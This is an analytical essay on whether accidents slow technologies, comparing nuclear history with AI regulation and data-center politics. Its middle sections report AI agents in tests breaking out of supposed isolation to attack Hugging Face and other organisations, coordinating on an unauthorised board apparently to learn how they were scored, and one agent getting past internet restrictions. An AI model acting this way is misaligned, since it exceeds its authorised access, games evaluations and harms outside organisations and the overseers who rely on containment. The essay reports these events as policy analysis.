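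In a working paper, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) conclude the opposite, that the accident halted the growth of the American nuclear fleet. They estimate that nuclear power could otherwise have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths by replacing fossil fuels. They start from a goal of 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but utilities had stopped ordering at anything like that pace several years before the accident. They therefore attribute losses to the accident that falling demand had already made likely.

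The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed the politics of nuclear power. The industry had assured the public that such an accident could not happen, and new safety rules could not restore the credibility it lost. The people who made use of the accident were already organised. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts that opponents of plants such as Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire had taught themselves reactor engineering and regulatory law before 1979.

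### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread fallout over much of Europe. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the growth in operating reactors before and after the accident in 34 countries. Growth fell by about 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in the average democracy, depending on the statistical controls, and by at most 0.3 elsewhere. The paper is still marked preliminary.

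They count reactors when they begin operating, often a decade or more after a utility ordered them. This weakness matters a great deal for the United States, which had the largest fleet. American orders ended in 1978, so the fleet would have stopped growing in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl. Makarin and his colleagues note that the American fleet kept growing after Three Mile Island, but that growth also came from orders placed in the early 1970s. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* grants that fear of radiation contributed to the drop in construction but says there were other reasons.

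The study's evidence on politics is better because it follows the same politicians before and after the accident. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were not clearly less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, members who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, especially on close votes. The companies also gave about 40% more, relative to other firms, in the election cycle of the accident, although that estimate is statistically weak.

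In the British Parliament, members sponsored by miners' unions each began to give about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month, when the average member gave 0.02. They did not talk more about hospitals, health or clean air, and members sponsored by other unions did not change in the same way. If fear for public safety had been the main motive, it should have shown up in some of these comparisons. More likely, coal's representatives saw a chance to weaken a competitor. An accident can thus strengthen people who wanted a technology stopped for largely unrelated reasons.

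Old reactors and fossil fuels took the place of the plants that were never built. The average reactor in democracies became nearly four years older relative to other countries, because owners ran existing plants past their planned retirement, and the researchers estimate that older reactors have more accidents. They also estimate that the added air pollution led to roughly 318 million years of life lost worldwide, by multiplying 389 reactors never built by about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. They warn readers not to take this figure literally. The calculation requires growth to have continued at the old rate for 38 years, and a similar extrapolation for the United States gives 173 additional reactors at a time when utilities had stopped ordering any, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*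 (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also found that nuclear capacity reduces the use of coal plants.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Several governments then reconsidered their nuclear programmes. China paused approvals of new plants, but Japan and Germany made the largest changes, in different ways.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan closed its reactors and then required each one to pass a new review. By May 2012 none was running, for the first time in 42 years, according to Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). Two restarted that summer. The government set up a new regulator in September 2012 and introduced stricter standards in July 2013. The first reactor restarted under those standards in August 2015. By 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had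 restarted. One of them, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, had been idle for almost 14 years.

The Fukushima accident did no damage in Germany, but the government shut almost half the country's nuclear plants at once and planned to close the rest by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023. The accident was less of a turning point than it looks, because the 2011 decision largely restored a phase-out that Germany had adopted in 2002 and postponed only in the autumn of 2010.

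In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data to estimate that the lost electricity was replaced mostly by coal power and imports. They put the social cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), gave about $12 billion and 1,100 additional deaths a year. The revision shows how sensitive such estimates are, though even the lowest figure is large.

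Japan's approach was easier to reverse. In its 2014 energy plan, the government promised to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. In its February 2025 plan, it dropped that promise and chose to make full use of existing plants, partly because it expected AI data centres to need more electricity. Even so, most of Japan's reactors lost more than a decade of operation or never ran again. A review can therefore hold back a technology for about as long as a ban if few applicants pass it.

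### The Hugging Face incident

A widely reported AI accident happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of many AI agents, which it believed it had isolated, but between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

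METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed similar cases on 30 July. Its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

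The developers responded with a series of pauses. The dates and lengths in the table come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and contemporary reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | internal work on its model Astra that did not meet stricter controls | not stated |
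| 18 August | OpenAI | reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | its largest planned training run | until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | outside cyber tests, and some higher-risk training | several weeks for the training |
| about 25 September | OpenAI | other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | until it is confident in new safeguards |
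| 28 September | OpenAI | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | no new date |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for the results.

These pauses are the clearest sign that incidents can slow AI, because the companies stopped work they had planned to do. But the August pauses were short, and OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September. Even if a developer stopped all its work for two weeks, which OpenAI did not do, it would lose only about half a point on a capability index where its models gain 12 points a year, as in the earlier example.

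The incident was also not the only reason for them. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level of cyber capability, so it would have had grounds for caution even without the attack on Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India traced the broader pause in September to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. In that case a safety review delayed the release. The events of July may have made OpenAI more willing to act on a bad result, but no public evidence shows what it would have done without them.

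### Investigations and the midterm elections

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, citing the Hugging Face breach as the reason. A larger federal inquiry, by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Axios. An official of the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies.

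In Congress, too, the incidents seem to have added subjects to an agenda that was already growing. In June, a month before the attack, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a frontier safety bill that would require companies to report incidents. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) connects the new Congress's expected focus on cybersecurity to the recent breaches by AI agents, and lists bills that would make developers liable for hacking by their agents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November more than two dozen House members formed a caucus that would help establish the causes when an AI system malfunctions.

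On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll for NBC, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Because the question combined two subjects, a voter worried about the electricity bill could give the same answer as one worried about rogue agents. Some supporters of regulation still read the combined 56% as a mandate to make AI safer. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the same percentages as being about data centers alone. It adds that 76% of voters would oppose a new data center in their community, and many places also voted on ballot measures to restrict data centers.

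AI also did not decide the election by itself. Voters most often named the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, and Donald Trump's approval stood at 38% (CBS News, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that those voters tended to oppose data centers nearby. Nobody knows how many votes the July attack changed. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but it cannot show a change without results for the same question from before July.

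A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the sale of AI chips to China also broke in November. According to Lau and colleagues, it strengthened support in both parties for tighter export controls. If there is a burst of AI legislation in 2027, historians will have to separate the effects of this scandal from those of the hacking incidents.

AP reported on 4 December that Congress had still not agreed on the main content of a federal law, nearly five months after the attack. The agreement that six company heads signed with Trump in September is voluntary. The response may have been slow partly because no agency had powers over AI comparable to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could change its requirements after Three Mile Island without a new law. Binding rules on AI therefore have to pass a divided Congress first. If Congress gives an agency standing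 powers, later incidents could lead to rules much faster.

### Why incidents are an unreliable route

People can draw different lessons from the same incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be evidence that AI agents pursue a goal by means nobody approved, that large groups of agents can coordinate, or that OpenAI isolated its test badly. People who accept the last explanation will want better test environments and may see no reason to slow AI. People disagree in a similar way about Three Mile Island. Some think regulators overreacted, while others think the added safety costs were ones the industry should have paid from the start.

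Rules made after an accident may also aim at the wrong danger. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with flaws that Western plants did not share, but the fear caused by the accident hurt nuclear power in general. In Germany, the response to the danger of nuclear power increased air pollution from coal. AI policy after the hacking incidents could concentrate on cyberattacks and do little about automated AI research or biological weapons, which worry many supporters of delay more. Voters' anger at data centers could lead to rules on electricity prices without changing how models are tested.

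The attention an accident draws also fades. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that people in Swedish areas with more Chernobyl fallout were less favourable to nuclear power immediately after the accident, but that the difference began to shrink in the late 1980s. British newspapers covered Chernobyl heavily for about a month. In the 1990s, the US Congress attacked the stricter enforcement that had followed Three Mile Island. By 2026 the American regulator was considering whether to let some companies build reactors without a thick containment structure if they showed on paper that this would be safe. In SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*, the physicist Edwin Lyman objects that the United States is now adopting practices that the regulator criticised in the Soviet system in 1989.

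Some effects of an accident outlast public attention. Makarin and colleagues found that fossil-fuel companies gave more to political campaigns for over a decade after Chernobyl. Germany's nuclear plants also stayed closed. Accidents seem to have lasting effects when someone passes a law or makes an irreversible decision during the brief alarm, or when an organised group has its own reasons to keep acting afterwards.

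Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that even a severe warning shot would lead to a sensible response. A warning shot is an accident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he notes that the COVID-19 pandemic killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments still did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He expects coordination on AI to be much harder, because few people profit from gain-of-function research and AI has far more money behind it.

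The comparison is good evidence against assuming that an accident will slow a technology, but the two cases differ. Nobody has established that laboratory research caused the pandemic, whereas OpenAI itself attributed the July attack to its agents within about a week. Trump also responded in May 2025 by ordering a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but that was five years after the pandemic began and covered only one country's funding. If AI capabilities advance as fast as many developers expect, a rule that takes five years could arrive after the systems it was meant to prevent have been built.

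Soares also sets a higher standard than some supporters of delay need, because he asks whether governments would respond well enough to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who mainly wants more time could be satisfied with clumsy rules, as Katja Grace was when she argued that obstructing a technology takes little understanding. The history of nuclear power partly supports her argument, since fear and poorly aimed rules did delay reactors. But they delayed safer new plants while older ones kept running.

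### Welcoming harm and disclosing it

The record does not show with any confidence that a smaller disaster would lead to rules that prevent a larger one. A person who believes that delay could prevent a catastrophe may start to hope for a smaller disaster first, because the world seems better off if an accident that kills a hundred people leads to rules that save a million. But the accident might lead to no rules, or bad ones, and nobody can choose its size in advance. Its victims also have not agreed to die for the sake of better rules.

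Privately hoping for harm may injure no one, but the danger is that it can change how people act. A researcher who finds a serious flaw might wait to report it because a public failure would be more persuasive. A campaigner might oppose a safeguard that makes accidents less likely because it also makes AI more acceptable. Both would then be helping to bring about the harm that safety work is meant to prevent.

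Exaggeration is dishonest, and it can also lose the public's trust. The nuclear industry lost that trust in part by promising that a serious accident couldn't happen. Campaigners who present every failed test as a near-catastrophe risk losing it too when people check the details. An accurate account of the Hugging Face case includes both the 700 agents that joined the attack and METR's view that they were mainly trying to understand a scoring system.

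People can favour honest disclosure of accidents whether or not they want AI slowed. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Moscow acknowledged the accident. Once the causes were known, engineers examined and upgraded every other reactor of the same type, and governments promised to notify one another of accidents that could cross borders. Those improvements required accurate information about a failure but did not require anyone to stop building reactors.

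Companies still have a reason to stay silent if they expect to face investigations and delays for disclosing an accident while a competitor that hides one faces neither. Voluntary reporting then puts the most candid developer at a disadvantage. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem by binding every developer, provided that the penalty for concealing an incident outweighs the consequences of admitting it. Concealment can also harm a company if it is discovered. The Japanese utility Chūbu Electric falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant and, according to the country's nuclear regulator, tried to hide the evidence after an investigation began. In September 2026 its president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors.

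## What happened to nuclear power in countries with other rules?

American nuclear rules did not apply abroad, and other countries kept building reactors after construction stalled in the United States in the 1970s. American builders started no reactors between 1978 and 2013. In that time, France finished most of its fleet, South Korea built nearly all of its own, and China went from having no nuclear power to running the world's largest reactor construction programme.

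The table's cost and construction data come from Pielke. The last column uses the January 2026 edition of *Under Construction*, a list from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency.

| Country | Reactors in the data | Construction time | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 40–60 months in the 1960s, 150–200 by the late 1970s | rose from about $1,000 to nearly $11,000 | 0 |
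| France | 66 | 65–90 months for the standard series | rose slowly within the series, faster when designs changed | 0 |
| South Korea | 28 | 50–58 months, then 72–79 for the newest | fell from about $3,500 to $1,690, then rose to as much as $2,061 | 2 |
| China | 58 | 60–72 months | fell from about $5,180 to about $1,300 | 29 |

The Chinese costs and construction times come from a 2025 Nature article by Liu, He and colleagues, *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* The Chinese costs are in 2020 dollars and the others are in 2010 dollars. Liu and colleagues warn that exchange rates and inflation distort comparisons between countries, so the trend within each country is more reliable than the gaps between countries.

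### Why costs rose less abroad

France and South Korea each had one national utility build a few designs many times. France repeated its 900-megawatt reactor through the late 1970s and early 1980s. South Korea chose a standard design in 1984 and built it in series. The overnight cost of South Korean reactors, which excludes interest during construction, fell by about half between those begun in 1972 and those begun in 1997, although nobody has audited the utility's figures. The newest South Korean reactors in the data are larger, and they took longer to build, partly because of a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts.

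Other countries did less well. Koomey and colleagues point out that costs also rose in West Germany, Canada and India, and they think the usual French figures are too low. France's national auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-opening costs. With those costs and all the interest the utility reported, the French fleet cost €106 billion instead of €73 billion.

France's latest reactor, Flamanville 3, cost far more than its predecessors. Liu and colleagues charted it at about $4,000 per kilowatt, the lowest published estimate, and later added that a 2025 review by the French auditors put the cost above $10,000. Pielke calculates that the two new Vogtle reactors in Georgia cost about $10,800 per kilowatt. France was never subject to the American regulator, so costs can get this high without American rules. Both projects followed long gaps in construction, and the loss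 of practice may explain as much of the cost as regulation does.

In China, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed largely stable since. They mainly credit domestic manufacturing. China first imported whole reactors, while Chinese firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010, these firms began making complex, safety-critical components. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with more domestic parts cost less, but their builders also had more experience, so it is unclear how much the parts alone saved. Cheap state loans cannot explain the decline, because the costs are overnight costs, which exclude interest. Few independent checks of Chinese cost data exist.

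China achieved this while still requiring licences. *Nuclear Power in China*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, describes four separate approvals, for the site, construction, fuel loading and operation. American utilities once needed only two licences. The Chinese regulator has also adopted some rules that parallel American ones. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the rules are stable and that one central authority coordinates standard designs across the country.

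Oversight may also have been less thorough in practice. In January 2011 a research office of China's cabinet, the State Council, warned that the regulator had only 1,000 staff, who earned less than people in the industry, and that it would need more than four times as many by 2020. The World Nuclear Association responds to such concerns by noting that China has had no incident above level 2 on the seven-level international scale. The cost data do not show whether the savings came from efficiency or from lighter inspection.

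### China's pause after Fukushima

On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami struck Fukushima, China's State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks of all existing projects. It also held back four approved reactors that were due to start that year. Builders continued work on the 26 reactors already under construction. Approvals formally resumed in October 2012, after 19 months. Yurman (2012) reported in *China restarts approvals of new nuclear reactor construction projects* that China would build more slowly, only on the coast and only with newer designs.

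In practice, the interruption lasted much longer. According to Fox Business' *China approves 1st nuclear power project since lifting post-Fukushima building moratorium*, the first new project approved after the accident was two additional reactors in Liaoning province. The government approved about eight plants in 2015 but none from 2016 to 2018, according to Yicai Global. It approved three more projects in July 2019. Sixth Tone (2019) also links the second halt to Fukushima, but the 2015 approvals suggest the accident wasn't the only reason. Inland plants, some of which were due to start in 2011, waited many years because officials worried about river pollution and drought.

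Before the Fukushima accident, Chinese projections for 2020 had reached 70 to 80 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. After it, the government set a target of 58 gigawatts. At the end of 2025 China had about 62 gigawatts, still below the lowest of those projections for 2020. The accident may not account for the whole shortfall, because the State Council's research office had already advised limiting the target to 70 gigawatts to protect quality.

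Still, the pause did not end the programme, and the government has approved around ten reactors a year since 2022. *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026), from the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, counts 36 reactors under construction in China, about half of the world's total. The count was 29 in January, but China started building only two reactors in the first five months of 2026, so the increase probably reflects late reporting. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, gives late reporting as a reason why such counts differ. *China Is on Track to Being World’s Top Nuclear Energy Producer* (Lin, 2026) reports that China's own regulator counted 39 in April, plus 11 approved but not yet under construction.

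The pause in approvals probably cost little, since it only affected plants that nobody had started building. But China also demanded changes to existing and half-built plants. Its 2012 safety plan called for about $13 billion of improvements at 41 reactors, or roughly $320 million each. Similar demands after Three Mile Island helped ruin American projects. The Chinese companies, however, belonged to the state, which wanted the plants finished and guaranteed the companies stable electricity prices and cheap loans.

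### Did American rules slow the technology everywhere?

Jeffrey Heninger (2023) argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that a slowdown in the leading country might hold back new inventions there and elsewhere, even if construction continues abroad. He draws on his research into technologies that societies have held back. In his view, American rules seem to have significantly affected nuclear research worldwide, although they applied only in the United States. His evidence is that countries still build designs from before 1970.

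He includes reactors that people often present as new. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969. China's pebble-bed reactor, which began producing power in 2021, follows a German demonstration reactor that started in 1967.

Heninger's explanation is that most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, which need capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. If regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually does not reappear in another country. Copying is easier because the designs already exist and are known to work. He concludes that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading. On this view, a slowdown in the leading country would slow the most advanced work everywhere, while other countries kept building what they already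 knew how to build.

The origins of the foreign programmes partly support him. South Korea's first commercial reactor came from the American company Westinghouse. France first built its own gas-cooled reactors but based the large fleet that followed on an American design. China learned from the French and later bought Westinghouse's AP1000. If American companies had kept developing and selling new types of reactor, these countries would probably have had newer ones to copy.

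But his claim depends on what counts as a design. Most new reactors heat water under pressure, as many did in the 1960s, but new petrol cars also share their basic operating principle with nineteenth-century ones. The AP1000 relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, where older plants need pumps. The State Council's research office said that reactors of the AP1000's generation were, by calculation, a hundred times as safe as those of the previous generation. China has since enlarged the AP1000 into the CAP1400 and connected the first one to the grid in October 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *China (mainland)*.

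Chinese and Russian engineers have also built small reactors. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* lists one operating on land in China and one at sea in Russia, with a 300-megawatt Russian reactor under construction. IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France* reports that Linglong One, a 125-megawatt Chinese reactor, was in its last tests before operation in August 2026. These are advances in engineering, but none of them has yet changed what nuclear power costs or how countries use it.

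The AP1000 reactor is awkward for both sides of the argument. Americans designed it and the American regulator approved it while American utilities were starting no new reactors, so invention continued in the United States after construction had stopped. But China's most advanced large reactor came from an American design, as Heninger would expect.

American regulation explains his other examples less well. The Oak Ridge experiment ended in 1969, two years before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and before most of the new safety guides. The German reactor ran until 1988 under German rules. Someone other than the American regulator of the 1970s and 1980s must have decided not to develop these reactor types further.

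Nuclear technology also changes slowly for reasons other than regulation. A reactor takes at least several years to build and then runs for decades, so engineers can try few new ideas in a career. Koomey and colleagues contrast reactors with solar panels, which factories make in large numbers and can improve with each batch. The countries that kept costs down did so by repeating old designs. When France replaced its proven American design with a national version in the 1980s, its costs rose sharply. A utility that wants cheap electricity may therefore prefer an old design even where new ones are allowed.

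The stall in American nuclear power probably took money and talented people away from the field. How much it slowed invention abroad is unknown, because nobody has separated its effect from those of cost, long construction times and the preference for proven designs.

### Civil power and weapons

American safety licensing covered civil reactors but not nuclear weapons. The weapons laboratories and the reactors that made plutonium for bombs belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission and later to the Department of Energy, and needed no licence from the civil regulator. The Navy kept commissioning nuclear submarines through the 1980s. Their reactors heat water under pressure, like most civil ones, but the government bought them for military reasons and did not need them to be cheaper than coal.

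Civil licensing had just as little effect on weapons programmes abroad. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 but produced almost no nuclear electricity until the early 1990s, and North Korea has weapons but no commercial nuclear plant. Japan has built more than 50 reactors and has no weapons. A civil programme can still help a military one. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

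Heninger thinks attempts to restrain nuclear weapons have had mixed results. About ten countries have them, though far more could. In his view, India, Pakistan and North Korea seem to have roughly the capabilities that the superpowers had in the 1940s and 1950s. He also notes that the most powerful bomb ever was tested in 1961, which he attributes partly to test bans. But explosive power is a poor measure of progress, because designers later concentrated on smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. Any restraint came from treaties and political pressure, not from rules on power plants.

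A state can therefore regulate civil uses of a technology heavily while exempting uses it considers vital to its security. If a government licensed AI companies but exempted its own military projects, the rules would delay only commercial developers.

### What being overtaken cost

Little construction moved abroad because of the American stall. Electricity cannot cross the Pacific, so a utility that cancelled a reactor in Ohio could not buy the power from China instead. China built reactors to meet its own growing demand and would probably have done so anyway. An AI customer, by contrast, can switch to a foreign model within minutes, so the nuclear case is weak evidence that customers would stay with a delayed developer.

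Growth in China did not make up for stagnation elsewhere either. Over 20 years China gained about 50 reactors and the rest of the world lost about as many, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) puts nuclear power's share of the world's electricity at 9% in 2025, down from around 17% in the mid-1990s. *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (Ihédate, 2026) counts only 11 countries building reactors at the start of 2026, five fewer than two years earlier. American rules cannot explain all of this, since countries such as Germany had their own reasons to give up nuclear power.

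The industry's leadership moved to China and Russia. Over the past decade, 94% of the reactors that began construction worldwide were Chinese or Russian designs, according to the IEA. China drew on Westinghouse's technology to develop the CAP1400 reactor, which it now owns and wants to export. In the United States, 30 years without new projects left a shortage of experienced workers and suppliers. Vogtle's new reactors cost roughly six to eight times as much per kilowatt as China's newest ones, although exchange rates make the ratio uncertain. The second Vogtle reactor cost less than the first, so some of the lost skill returns with practice.

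China has been slow to overtake the United States in nuclear power because American plants kept running after construction stopped. In 2025 China produced only 62% as much nuclear electricity as the United States. Yicai's *China May Overtake US as World's Top Nuclear Power Operator by 2030* reports that China's industry association expects the country to have more operating capacity than the United States before 2030, about half a century after the last American order of the first boom. An AI developer that stopped building new models could not rely on its existing ones to keep its lead for that long, because rivals can make a model outdated within months.

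The United States also got much less nuclear power than expected. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Heninger thinks this probably slowed economic growth, though other industries kept innovating. Coal and gas plants supplied much of the electricity expected from nuclear plants, and they polluted the air.

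China has not gained a decisive advantage from its lead in building reactors. Nuclear power supplies less than 5% of its electricity, and the share has fallen for four years in a row. China installed an estimated 275 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first 11 months of 2025, compared with 2.5 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity in the whole year. By falling behind, the United States lost an export industry and the benefit of cleaner air, but it did not lose much national power, because other fuels can generate the same electricity. Opponents of an AI slowdown believe that a country that falls behind in AI will have no such substitute.

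## Which stages of AI development can regulation hold up?

American regulators could stop a nuclear plant because it stood on a known site and needed their permission to run. A finished AI model is only a large computer file, but making one takes scarce chips, huge buildings and a lot of electricity. Its development has five stages: obtaining chips, building and powering data centers, training, internal use, and release. Regulators can see and stop some stages far more easily than others, but delaying the easiest ones to stop doesn't always slow progress the most.

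### What a regulator can see and stop

A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips that frontier developers use, so a government can find out who is buying them and block a sale, as the United States does with some exports. Tracking the chips after delivery is harder. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia announced only in late 2026 that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are. Developers could also keep using the chips they already own under a ban on new sales. A ban of a month would hardly matter, but one of a year or two could hold back the next generation of models, which usually needs more compute than the last. The same chips run scientific simulations and many ordinary products, so a general limit on purchases would affect people who have nothing to do with frontier models.

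Data centers are hard to hide. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026) describes a campus at Abilene that belongs to OpenAI's Stargate project. By September, Oracle had delivered six buildings there totaling 618 megawatts, more than half the output of a large reactor. Authorities can withhold a building permit, an environmental permit or a connection to the grid. But the officials who issue permits don't know what the computers will do, and a campus may train a frontier model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. Blocking construction also has a delayed effect on AI development. Amazon planned to start building a $2 billion data center in Sunbury, Ohio, in 2028, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, so the ban that Sunbury's voters passed in November cannot affect any model trained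 before 2028.

Training happens inside a data center that is already running, and from outside it looks much like other computing. A regulator therefore depends on the developer's reports, on whistleblowers, or on inspectors with access like that of the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Stopping a training run is technically easy, because the developer can save the half-trained model and continue from it later. A stop delays the next model by roughly as long as the stop lasts, though the company can meanwhile use the chips for smaller experiments or for paying customers.

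Internal use is the hardest stage to observe, because it involves no customers, announcements or new buildings. A regulator would have to know which employees and automated programs are using a model, and for what. But if the model speeds up AI research, pausing its internal use could slow progress more than delaying its release for the same length of time.

Anyone can see when a company releases a model, and a government can forbid the company to offer it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people have copies that no order can recall. Blocking a release reduces the developer's sales and keeps the model from users, but has little direct effect on the development of the next model.

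### Why pre-release review leaves research running

During a pre-release review, the developer's engineers can keep using the model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor, so delaying the release does not stop the model from speeding up their research. If a hypothetical new model let them do 50% more research each month, they would do as much during a three-month review as they previously did in four and a half months.

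The review can still slow research indirectly. A company that cannot sell its best model earns less and may have less to spend on the next training run. It also learns less from users, and some of its researchers have to answer the reviewers' questions. These effects matter more to a small developer than to one with rich investors and older models that still sell. A long review also widens the gap between the models inside the company and those the public knows, which is a drawback for supporters of delay because legislators would be judging AI by its weaker versions.

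A release rule would also not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened during the kind of test that a safety review may require.

Some bills in Congress would reach further, though none has become law. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", so ordinary use of AI in research would continue. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. These additions would make internal use easier to see but would not stop it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates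 a safety agency.

### How AI compares with a nuclear plant

Delay was expensive for nuclear builders because of several features of their projects. Data centers share most of them, but model releases share few.

| Feature of nuclear construction | Data center | Model release |
|---|---|---|
| Owner spends heavily before earning anything | Yes, though buildings can open one at a time | Partly, but older models keep earning |
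| Project cannot leave its site | Yes, once construction starts | No |
| Rules change during the work | Yes, in Texas in 2026 | Possible, but mostly means more testing |
| Opponents can take part in decisions | Yes, and some towns let them force a vote | Rarely |
| Buyers have cheaper alternatives | Few so far | Yes, older or rival models |

A finished data center waiting for electricity accrues interest on its whole cost, as a finished reactor did while waiting for a licence. Its chips also become outdated, which makes each idle month more expensive. But the owner can open a data center campus in parts, whereas a reactor produces nothing until it is complete. Abilene's first buildings could run while crews were still working on the last two.

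Texas also changed its rules after developers had committed money. Most large applicants had to deposit $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, or $50 million for a 1,000-megawatt project, to enter a joint study of new grid connections, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Ten days after that deadline, the governor ordered an audit and the grid operator suspended the study. The operator had planned to check applicants' claims during the study but now had to check them first, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer that withdrew would get back only 20% of the security left after paying the utility's costs.

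Late decisions can force rework even without a political order. CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design* describes grid studies that reveal the need for major changes just before a data center is due to switch on. A developer that has already invested billions then needs a whole new study. This resembles the nuclear plants that had to change when they were half built, although a new grid study doesn't usually mean tearing out concrete.

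Opponents of data centers have more direct power than opponents of nuclear plants had at federal hearings. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, 229 valid signatures were enough to put a ban on the ballot, and more than 76% of voters supported it. The developer of a $900 million project there had already withdrawn its zoning request after residents filled public meetings.

A model release is much less exposed to this kind of pressure. No neighbour has a legal right to a hearing, and the company can offer the same model from another country. Three months' delay at 8% interest adds only about 2% to the cost, using the same calculation as for nuclear plants earlier. The company would probably lose far more if customers left for a rival's newer model, but a rule that delays all rivals equally would prevent much of that loss.

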